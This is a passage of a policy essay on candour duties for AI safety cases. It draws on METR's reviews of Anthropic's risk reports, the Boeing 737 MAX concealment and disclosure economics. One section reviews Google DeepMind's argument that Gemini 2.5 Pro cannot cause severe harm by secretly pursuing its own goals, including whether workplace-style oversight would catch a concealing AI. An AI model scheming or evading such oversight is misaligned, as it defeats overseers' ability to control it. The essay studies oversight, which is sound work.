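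Anthropic was expected to correct the count, but the survey had a more serious flaw. The lowest estimate an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 2 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45 per cent. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not rule out that they had influenced people, though it had no reason to think anyone had been strongly pressured.

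METR concluded that the evidence in this part of the report was inadequate, but still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the model having been public for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR also said in its earlier review that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would have neither reassurance. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion about automated research if it had relied on the developer's evidence alone.

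Anthropic also volunteered to METR, in private, that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the company's other experiments. That response was reasonable, but it shows why a developer might hesitate to admit an error even when the correction is in its favour.

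### How METR published its disagreements

METR's criticism led Anthropic to make changes. An earlier draft of the pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9, even though METR had added some issues in the meantime. But METR published only the final version, so readers could not see most of what Anthropic had fixed.

In 2026 METR began to publish two versions of its reviews, one of the developer's original report and one of the revised report. It received the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February, sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and received a revised report on 3 March. The revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first review, because it assessed the report as METR had originally received it. A regulator should also keep both versions. If it keeps only the final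 exchange, nobody can later tell whether the developer found its own mistakes or someone else did.

METR's "updated" review of the section on automated research in May was odder, because it assessed changes that Anthropic had not yet made public. METR (2026) promised a further review if the changes Anthropic actually made affected its opinion. This saved time, but the public could not yet check the correction when METR recorded no remaining problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

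The reviews of Opus 4.6 also mark issues that METR dropped or downgraded because of private information from Anthropic. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for harmful incentives in the model's training exercises. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the exercises, but that staff had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Readers must still trust Anthropic about the staff check, but they know that the scan did not cover every exercise.

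METR looked much less closely at facts that Anthropic had left out of the Opus 4.6 report altogether than at those it had redacted. METR examined each of the five redacted passages and found the redactions justified, though it had minor objections to two of the labels and thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage. But it did not consider whether the report should have included the facts that Anthropic had shared only in correspondence. The section on automated research relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, but it had no redactions for METR to assess.

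### Who decides what the reviewer may publish

Anthropic could read each review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. It changed nothing in the 2025 review. For both reviews in the first half of 2026, it had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. The only edit to those two came in March, when METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR could also say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable.

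An unused veto can still make a reviewer more cautious, and outsiders can't measure that effect. METR said in both reviews that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions. It had come closer to that in a separate early 2026 project on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then chose which of their non-public evidence METR could reveal, but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

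METR could not give that assurance in November, when it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had interviewed staff and seen data on training and computing power, along with results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times, and METR said its own was higher because it included models the company had not yet released.

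METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the disclosure that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence.

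Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made it "harder for others to check METR's work". But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

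That is a serious argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, and so from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a regulator bound by confidentiality. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so a second expert reader would have been useful.

### Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case from the published paper

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, dated April 2026, describes a review by a group with no confidential access. In the safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but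 otherwise they had only what the company had published.

Much of their criticism concerns things they could not find out but METR could have asked Google DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it purely as research. The company said the case covered "internal deployment", but not whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind also had not published the hazard analysis that engineers in other industries would expect, though one may exist.

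The reviewers could still test the reasoning. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary workplace oversight stops people from causing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional skill at concealment to cause it. The company said threat modelling and examples supported this premise, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They cited two accidents in which ordinary controls failed without anyone needing to deceive them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

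CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of deaths or casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They also objected that the company relied on tests of the finished model and offered no assurance about how it had built the model or managed safety. These are high standards for a document that may have been a research exercise. The reviewers acknowledged that the gaps were common across the field, and praised the company for setting out its argument, and some of the argument's weaknesses, more openly than most.

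The reviewers began by trying to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the authors' natural bias towards their own conclusion. They then wrote three "counter-cases", each attacking an important part of the argument. These resemble the "risk case" that Buhl and colleagues suggested a third party might write. The exercise suggests that capable outsiders can supply much of the missing opposition with four person-months of work, if they can read the safety case.

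When evidence has to stay secret, they recommend that the developer disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers under controlled conditions. A critic who knows that an unpublished hazard analysis supports a particular step can then ask the regulator to check it.

This is good advice, but it applies only to evidence that the developer relies on. A developer could follow it perfectly and never mention a damaging test, because that test plays no role in its argument. It would help more if reviewers followed another of their suggestions and asked the developer which parts of its case it considers weakest, ideally after deciding for themselves.

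### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic cannot veto what the METR employees publish about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

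An embedded evaluator has a major advantage over one who receives a file, because someone who works beside the engineers may hear about tests that nobody wrote up. Most of METR's earlier questions were about things that Anthropic had mentioned somewhere. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

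Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits to the evaluators. The exclusion for privileged material could matter most after an incident, because the evaluators may not see the best account of what went wrong if the company's lawyers run the investigation. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds architecture details because it fears leaks, as the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when they are important enough. The team works separately from METR's other staff, who cannot see its findings even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

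Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners. Experts quoted by Reuters had raised concerns about the reviewers' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them.

Most reviewers will also have less freedom than METR. Anthropic has created three levels of access, and at the lowest an evaluator needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report at that level. The chapter may well contain details nobody should publish, but a right to redact them would be enough to keep them private. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

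OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government. A company can scale back a voluntary promise like this without breaking any rule.

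### What a standing auditor would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes replacing these individual deals with a profession of auditors, who would use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. It sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole organisation as well as particular models. At the fourth, they could rule out material deception. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and accepts that the top two are not yet feasible.

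Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need access to a model's internals, its training process, the company's staff, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes safety decisions. The most sensitive material could go to a few members of the audit team, who would read it on the company's premises. The company could correct factual errors through a structured process, but could not influence the conclusions. A finding would lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer held. This would suit AI better than an annual audit, since a software update can make a correct finding misleading within days.

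The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, work on standard terms and observe a cooling-off period when they move between the two sides. A separate body would oversee the auditors by auditing them. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could be hired to do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the proposal. METR's experience at Anthropic nevertheless supports their main argument, because METR found the mistake in the staff survey only after seeing more of the underlying evidence.

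Somebody other than the company's managers should be able to order an audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, is a partial example. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report. METR still published reviews of two sections of that report, on 20 October and 5 November.

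The auditing proposal would let companies publish shortened or redacted reports, while their boards and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full text. A regulator reviewing a safety case should always receive the full text, and the developer should also have to hand over any passage it asked the auditor to remove.

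## Where the developer's interests diverge from the regulator's

Anthropic invited METR's criticism and corrected several of the errors it found. A company will probably be less willing to accept a correction that would cost it sales. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to need only a few hours of training on a computer before flying the new 737 MAX. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees protected that plan by hiding a change to the flight controls from the officials who decided what training to require. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

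### What the training group was not told

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which made its nose pitch up in a tight, high-speed turn. Airliners hardly ever make that turn with passengers aboard, but an aircraft that handles badly in it could fail the safety standards of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing dealt with the problem through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, without any command from the pilots.

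Boeing first designed MCAS to work only in that turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. It later extended the range down to 0.2, which covers the speeds around takeoff and landing. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) adds that Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees. Crash investigators found that false data from a single sensor could make the system push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's safety assessments had considered only one such push.

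One group at the FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, has different staff and managers and decides how much training pilots need when they switch from an older version of the aircraft. In its agreement with the Justice Department (2021), Boeing admitted that it had told the first group, but not the second, that MCAS would work across a wider speed range. The training group still believed what Boeing had told it in June 2015, that MCAS worked only in a particular high-speed turn. In August 2016 it provisionally chose Level B training, which a pilot could complete in hours on a tablet.

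The stricter alternative, Level D, required a full-flight simulator. Airlines would have had to pay for simulators costing millions of dollars and take pilots off passenger flights to use them. Level B therefore saved Boeing's customers money and gave them a reason not to buy a rival's new aircraft. Boeing had made Level B a stated design objective. In 2014 one of its technical pilots wrote that if the company lost Level B, people would blame him for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars".

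By November 2016 that pilot led the team responsible for keeping the training group informed. During a simulator session he noticed MCAS operating at low speed, and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them. Until then, this was a failure of internal communication, like the alarming test result that never reached the licensing team. But the two men now knew that the training group was relying on outdated information, and they did not correct the record, even when one of the group's officials asked about the simulator session. In July 2017 the group confirmed Level B in a report that did not mention MCAS, and airlines' manuals did not mention it either. The group learned of the wider speed range only after the first crash.

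No court tested this account at a trial of Boeing, and the agreement barred the company from contradicting it in public. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, of fraud in March 2022. The messages and emails are good evidence of what the training group was not told, but it is less certain that anyone intended to defraud it. The FAA's two groups could also have talked to each other, just as the nuclear regulator's staff could have told the licensing board about the fault at North Anna.

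### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the training group, but agreed to defer prosecution if Boeing met certain conditions. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) lists a penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and a $500 million fund for the victims' families. The penalty was less than a tenth of the total.

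According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*, prosecutors told the court in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The Justice Department specified in a later agreement that Boeing had not sufficiently integrated its ethics programme with its safety and quality programmes. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor.

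In 2025, the department agreed in principle to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the families, according to Value the Markets' *Justice Department reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he disagreed with the department's view that this served the public interest. Relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal in the federal appeal court.

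The case led to large payments, but neither Boeing nor Forkner was convicted. An AI regulator could hardly count on a similar prosecution to deter concealment, because this one took so long and so much depended on proving what two employees intended.

### The disclosure law of 2020

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by listing the information that makers of large airliners must give the FAA. The list is in subsection (e) of *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (49 U.S.C. 44704). A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design.

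A company must explain how certain systems work and how they might fail. These are the autopilot, the automatic throttle and any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. It must report any failure it expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results, and any poor handling quality that meets the rules only because software corrects it. It must also submit safety assessments of the systems concerned. Several of these requirements would have covered MCAS. The company must also report any later discovery or design change that would materially alter what it submitted.

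A list like this makes it harder for a company to claim it thought a fact was unimportant. But Congress wrote this one with only one kind of accident in mind. Still, the heading on handling would adapt well to AI. Under it, a developer would have to report any dangerous capability that only safeguards hold back, even if the finished product passed every test.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement on these subjects for the company. Losing that certificate may deter a technical pilot more than a fine on the employer would.

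The statute leaves the form and timing of disclosure to the FAA. In its 2024 proposal, the FAA would give companies three business days to report a new discovery. It also changed "any" to "all" in part of the list so that companies would submit "all, not just selected, information". For designs the FAA has already approved, the proposal would treat a company as knowing whatever is known to its current managers or to any employee involved in certification. This group would not necessarily include a junior engineer who saved a strange result.

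The FAA has apparently not finalized this proposal. In March 2026 it issued another notice on the subject, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2026). In an earlier notice of the same name, the FAA acknowledges that the notice does not have the force of law and asks companies to report a design change once they are more likely than not to adopt it, which is a practical way to keep speculative ideas out of the file.

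The law might not have ensured that the FAA's training group heard about MCAS, because it requires disclosure to the FAA as a whole, and Boeing had already told other FAA staff about the wider speed range. But the law also requires flight manuals to describe any system that acts without the pilot's command and to explain what to do if it fails. This remedy is more dependable because the manual informs pilots even if one part of the FAA doesn't tell another.

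### What one hidden result is worth

The two Boeing employees withheld a single fact. Some simple arithmetic shows how much a developer can gain by withholding a single test result.

Suppose a developer runs five independent tests. Each test has a 0.95 chance of coming out clean if the model is safe and a 0.5 chance if it is dangerous. The regulator initially considers the two possibilities equally likely.

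| What the regulator receives | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One clean result, picked at random | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| One clean result, picked by the developer from the five | 1.03 to 1 | 51% |
| All five results, all clean | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| All five results, four clean and one failed | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| All five results, three clean and two failed | 1 to 15 | 6% |

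The odds in the first row are 0.95 divided by 0.5. In the second row, the developer can produce a clean result unless the model failed all five tests. A safe model almost never fails all five, and a dangerous one does so only 1 time in 32, so a clean result barely changes the odds. In the fourth row, the chance of exactly one failure is about 0.20 if the model is safe (5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05) and 0.16 if it is dangerous (5 × 0.5⁵).

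Now suppose the developer has four clean results and one failure, but reports only the clean ones and lets the regulator believe it ran only four tests. The regulator will calculate odds of 13 to 1 that the model is safe (0.95⁴ divided by 0.5⁴), or a 93 per cent chance. With the failure included, the chance is 57 per cent. Hiding one failure multiplies the odds by ten, because a dangerous model is ten times as likely as a safe one to fail any test.

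Real tests are rarely independent. If five tests all use the same weak prompts, a dangerous model that passes one will probably pass the rest, so five passes could provide little more evidence of safety than one. The regulator therefore needs to know how similar the tests were as well as how many there were.

### Why silence should count against the developer

In theory, a regulator could defeat selective reporting by assuming the worst about anything the developer leaves out. Sanford Grossman reached this conclusion in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom reached it separately in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

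Suppose a safety test gives every model a score from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely. Developers may keep the score to themselves but cannot lie about it. If the regulator treats a silent developer as average, at 5.5, every developer with a score of 6 or more will publish it. The regulator then realises that the silent developers have scores from 1 to 5, which average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 will publish as well. This lowers the average again, and the process continues until only developers with a score of 1 have nothing to gain by publishing. The regulator can then treat silence as a score of 1 and needs no law requiring disclosure.

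The reasoning depends on the regulator knowing that every developer has a score. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that parties with poor results can otherwise stay silent. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. The regulator has no reason to treat those developers as worse than average, but it cannot distinguish them from developers that are hiding a result. In this example, developers with scores of 1 to 4 stay silent. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 4.6, so a developer whose model scored 1 appears nearly average.

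A safety case is much closer to Dye's situation, because the regulator rarely knows which tests the developer ran, let alone which it ran twice. A certified list of every test would help even without the results, because the regulator could draw conclusions from a missing score. The developer would usually do better to supply the score, unless it was terrible. But the regulator would have to be willing to act on a missing score, and officials may find it hard to refuse approval because of a result they have never seen.

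### The test nobody wants to run

A developer that must disclose every result can still avoid bad ones by testing less. Suppose the regulator in the five-test example will approve a model once it is 90 per cent confident that the model is safe. After four clean results, the regulator is 93 per cent confident. A fifth clean result would gain the developer nothing, because four are enough for approval. But the model has about an 8 per cent chance of failing the fifth test, and a failure would reduce the regulator's confidence to 57 per cent and block the release. A developer that cares only about approval will therefore stop after four tests.

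The regulator would want the developer to run the fifth test, because more than two in five of the models that failed it would be dangerous. Yet a developer that skips the test has hidden nothing, and everything in its report is true. A stricter disclosure rule makes the problem worse, because it guarantees that the regulator will see any failure and so gives the developer more reason to skip the test.

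*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies complied with formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted. An AI developer could likewise complete every test on a short official list and avoid the unlisted test that worries its engineers.

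The English duty of proper inquiry addresses deliberate ignorance of this kind, but someone has to decide afterwards how much inquiry was enough. A regulator can make that decision easier by setting in advance which tests to run and when to stop. It then knows that each result exists, so a missing one looks suspicious, as Grossman and Milgrom assumed. The regulator would still need to add tests as models change, or developers would learn to pass the fixed ones.

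Negligence law gives developers some reason to test anyway. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 American case about cargo lost because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs at the time had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap and obvious test might be liable even if its competitors skipped it too. But it would be held liable only after someone had suffered harm and traced it to the model.

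### Release dates, lawsuits and secrets

The release date is probably the most constant pressure on a developer. Kierans and colleagues argue that competition pushes AI companies to put improving their models' capabilities ahead of thorough safety work. Boeing, too, developed the 737 MAX in response to a rival's aircraft. A developer can reasonably ask the regulator to decide by a fixed date, because delay costs money even when the model is safe. But an approaching launch is not a good reason to restrict what the regulator sees.

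Lawsuits also give developers a reason to limit what they record and disclose. People who sue an American company can generally obtain relevant internal documents, and a regulator's promise to keep its own copy confidential will not usually prevent this. The technical pilots' messages show how damaging a few casual lines can be. A cautious lawyer might tell engineers to discuss bad results by telephone, or hire the testers through a law firm and claim that their findings are privileged. A developer has a legitimate interest in keeping its legal advice private, and can reasonably ask the regulator not to pass the file to people suing it. But neither interest should allow it to withhold a test result from the regulator.

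Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough records reduce liability for responsible companies. They cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation of nuclear security could also make insurance and finance easier to obtain. This is plausible for a developer whose records show that it found a problem and fixed it. But a developer that ignored a warning would be safer in court without a record of it, so fear of lawsuits discourages record-keeping most at the companies whose files the regulator most needs to read.

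Protecting trade secrets, as with Anthropic's redactions, is a better reason to withhold material from competitors than from a regulator bound to secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. A developer that would show its files to a potential buyer cannot easily claim that disclosure under a regulator's confidentiality rules is too risky.

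In a confidential review, a regulator can also infer more from a missing result than the public could. A developer might withhold even a good result from the public because disclosing it would reveal how the developer trained its model. That reason does not apply when the regulator can read the result in private.

Developers and regulators have much the same interest in security, since neither wants criminals to steal a model. This can justify making even the regulator read the most sensitive pages on the company's premises. However, a description of weak safeguards is often embarrassing as well as dangerous, and a developer may emphasise the danger to avoid the embarrassment. The regulator should decide how to handle such material after learning what it is.

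The developer and the regulator also both want to avoid a disaster. Boeing's 2021 settlement alone cost it far more than the "tens of millions" that its technical pilot had worried about, so candour would have served the company better. But the pilot was thinking about the blame he would face for losing Level B. A company's long-term interest in safety protects people only if the employees who handle the information have the same interest.

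This common interest also weakens as the possible harm grows. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and Kierans and colleagues warn that AI, like a nuclear accident, could cause more harm than any industry could pay for. A developer deciding whether to run another test may therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes, even if it judges its own interests correctly.

### Using corrections to soften or delay a finding

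Boeing could have corrected the FAA's mistake about MCAS in writing. Two days after the simulator session, the training group sent Boeing a draft of the report on the 737 MAX for comment. Boeing returned it five days later and proposed deleting a reference to MCAS because the system operated "outside normal operating envelope". That had reasonably described the original design, and the training group had earlier agreed to the deletion on the same grounds. Boeing did not tell the group that those grounds no longer applied. In January 2017 the chief technical pilot reminded the group to remove the reference.

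After the first crash, Boeing gave the training group a presentation stating that Boeing and the group had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS. This was true but misleading, because the presentation did not mention the pilots' messages or that the group had agreed without knowing the facts. By accepting Boeing's edit, the FAA had given Boeing a way to share the blame.

A developer's right to correct a regulator's draft can distort the findings even when every correction is accurate. Suppose the draft contains six mistakes, three that make the model look worse than it is and three that make it look better. If the developer points out only the first three, the final report has fewer errors, but all of them favour the developer. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring a developer that comments on a draft to correct every material error it knows of, including those in its favour.

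Disputes over wording are harder to control. A developer may object that "the safeguards failed" is too broad, since they failed in only 12 of 100 attempts, and propose "the safeguards were not fully effective in some test conditions". The objection has some merit, but the proposed sentence is vaguer and still omits the failure rate. The regulator could answer the objection by writing "the safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts", but an official tired from handling many comments may accept the developer's version instead.

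A developer that cannot release its model without approval will want the regulator to finish quickly. But if the model is already on sale and the regulator is drafting a critical finding, the developer benefits from delay because it keeps earning revenue during each extra round of comments. A developer with ten working days to answer each draft could keep a finding unpublished for six weeks by raising a new objection in each of three rounds. The regulator can prevent this by limiting the developer to one round of comments, or by restricting the model while considering the objections.

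Congress has tried to make such disputes in aviation more orderly. Under section 44704(g) of the U.S. Code, an applicant can appeal an FAA finding about its design, and the FAA must give written reasons for its decision. If a senior FAA official and the company discuss the appeal privately, the official must put the date, subject and participants' names on the public record when the decision comes out. A similar record for AI would let outsiders see that a developer had lobbied for a change, even if the finding had to stay secret.

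Under the same law, a disagreement goes to managers automatically if staff and the company do not resolve it by an agreed date. This prevents endless argument, but a company that expects managers to be more sympathetic than engineers could wait for the deadline. FAA certification staff directly involved in a dispute can also appeal, so an engineer can formally object if a manager has softened a finding. The law does not give airline pilots or passengers this right.

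## Comparing the cases and drafting a rule for AI safety cases

The regimes differ most on what an applicant should have known and who else may speak. In the table, the aviation row describes the law Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes, and the METR row describes a voluntary arrangement.

| Regime | Who is absent | Covers what the applicant should have known? | Which facts are material | Duty to correct | Who else may correct | Sanction | Opposed hearing? |
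|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English freezing order | The defendant | Yes | Whatever the judge needs to know | Not in Carr's summary | The defendant | Loss of the order, even if the judge would have made it anyway | Yes, at the return date |
| US surveillance order | The target, usually for good | Partly: the court expects whatever is in the FBI's files | Those that could influence the finding of probable cause | Yes, immediately on discovery | Appointed lawyers, the inspector general | Discipline, or prison for knowing falsehoods | Rarely |
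| US patent | Competitors | No | Those that support a rejection or contradict the applicant (in court, those that would have changed the result) | Only while a claim is pending | Anyone, once the patent is public | Unenforceable patent, if the applicant meant to deceive | Only in a lawsuit |
| US nuclear licence | Nobody, but outsiders lack the company's files | Yes for what it submits, no for later discoveries | Those a reasonable official should consider | Yes, within two working days of recognising the significance | Parties to public hearings | Fines graded by severity | Yes, before the licence |
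| EU AI Act | The public, evaluators, customers | Yes, through negligence | Those relevant to systemic risk, under the Code | Yes, under the Code | Scientific panel, complainants, whistleblowers | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, restriction or recall | Only for the developer's defence |
| California SB 53 | Everyone else, for internal-use summaries | Partly: an unreasonable mistake is no defence | Those that make a statement materially misleading | No express duty | Employees | Up to $1 million per violation | Only if the state sues |
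| UK AI Security Institute | Everyone else | No duty | No legal test | None | No statutory route | None | No |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | The public | No | Those essential for judging the model's abilities | None in law | Employees, other evaluators | Published criticism | No |
| US airliner design | Pilots and passengers | No | Those on a statutory list | Yes, for discoveries and design changes | FAA staff, by internal appeal | Up to $1 million per violation, loss of a pilot's certificate | No |

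Only the English courts both require an applicant to look for adverse facts and later hold a hearing where a well-informed opponent can expose what the applicant left out. The AI regimes mostly lack that hearing, so they depend more on what the developer volunteers.

### Where the comparison with ex parte hearings fails

In a confidential safety review, as in a hearing without notice, the decision-maker hears one account, has to rely on it, and keeps it from people who might contradict it. Carr called hearing only one side exceptional, justified by extreme urgency or the need for secrecy. A regulator reading confidential safety cases would hear only one side every time. If doing so temporarily justifies a strict duty of candour, doing so permanently should justify it at least as well.

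Public inquiries investigate for themselves, as regulators do and judges don't, but they still have trouble with one-sided evidence. *Reforming the Statutory Inquiry Warning Letter Process* (Ireton, 2025) says that witnesses who write their own statements are more likely than those interviewed by the inquiry to leave out evidence that doesn't support them, even when the inquiry asked for it. A safety case is this kind of statement, since the developer writes it.

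The comparison is weaker once the regulator has made its decision. A freezing order lasts until the hearing on the return date, but an approved model normally faces no such hearing, and nobody can reliably recall an open-weight model. A regulator could create a substitute by making approvals expire and requiring the developer to justify each renewal afresh. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives a good reason to keep approvals short. Some of the abilities that would undermine Google DeepMind's argument, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the company will be working to increase them.

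An AI safety case also has no single opponent like Orlov. Millions of people may bear some risk from an AI model, but hardly any of them know what happened in its tests. The developer gives no cross-undertaking in damages either.

The disputes are often scientific, and competent engineers may honestly disagree about whether a test reveals a dangerous capability. A regulator could adapt the English rule against mini-trials by penalising a developer for omitting a result, which is fairly easy to prove, but not for an honest and careful opinion about what the result meant.

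Finally, a regulator with access to the model can repeat a test, but a judge cannot rerun the events in dispute. People disagree about how much this reduces the need for candour.

### A strict duty of candour

The British government has proposed a broad duty of candour for public bodies in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after a football stadium disaster in which false accounts blamed the dead. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the text as it stood in July. A public body would have to tell an inquiry, without being asked, that it held relevant information. Once the inquiry directed it to help, it would have to point out anything particularly significant, correct errors and omissions, and act without favouring its own position. The duty could also cover some private companies,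 such as one that supplied defective software to a public body.

The UK's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* applies to inquiries and inquests, which usually begin after the harm has occurred. In late November 2026, the UK Parliament's page for the bill showed it in the House of Lords.

The argument for imposing a similar duty on AI developers is that only they know what they left out of a safety case. Candour is also more useful before a release than after a disaster, because the regulator can still prevent the harm.

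Developers might respond by testing less, so the rule also needs a duty of proper inquiry. The regulator can treat an untested claim as unsupported. It should also promise to penalize developers for hiding a bad result but never for the result itself, though the result may still delay the release.

Another objection is that frightened developers will send the regulator everything, as patent applicants did. The regulator can avoid this by asking for a complete list of tests, which officials can search without reading it all, and a statement of the most damaging evidence, with a page limit. It can then ask for the full records of any test that looks important. The Hillsborough bill provides another safeguard by letting the head of an inquiry announce that certain notifications are unnecessary.

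Lawyers could also turn each review into a dispute about disclosure, as they sometimes do with freezing orders. While the review is open, the regulator can demand the missing result and carry on, leaving any penalty until later.

### A narrow duty

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require less of developers. Companies above a certain size would have to publish summaries of their tests, results and safeguards, and justify any redactions. The law would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about whether a company was following its own safety framework. A state attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the developer would have 30 days to cure them.

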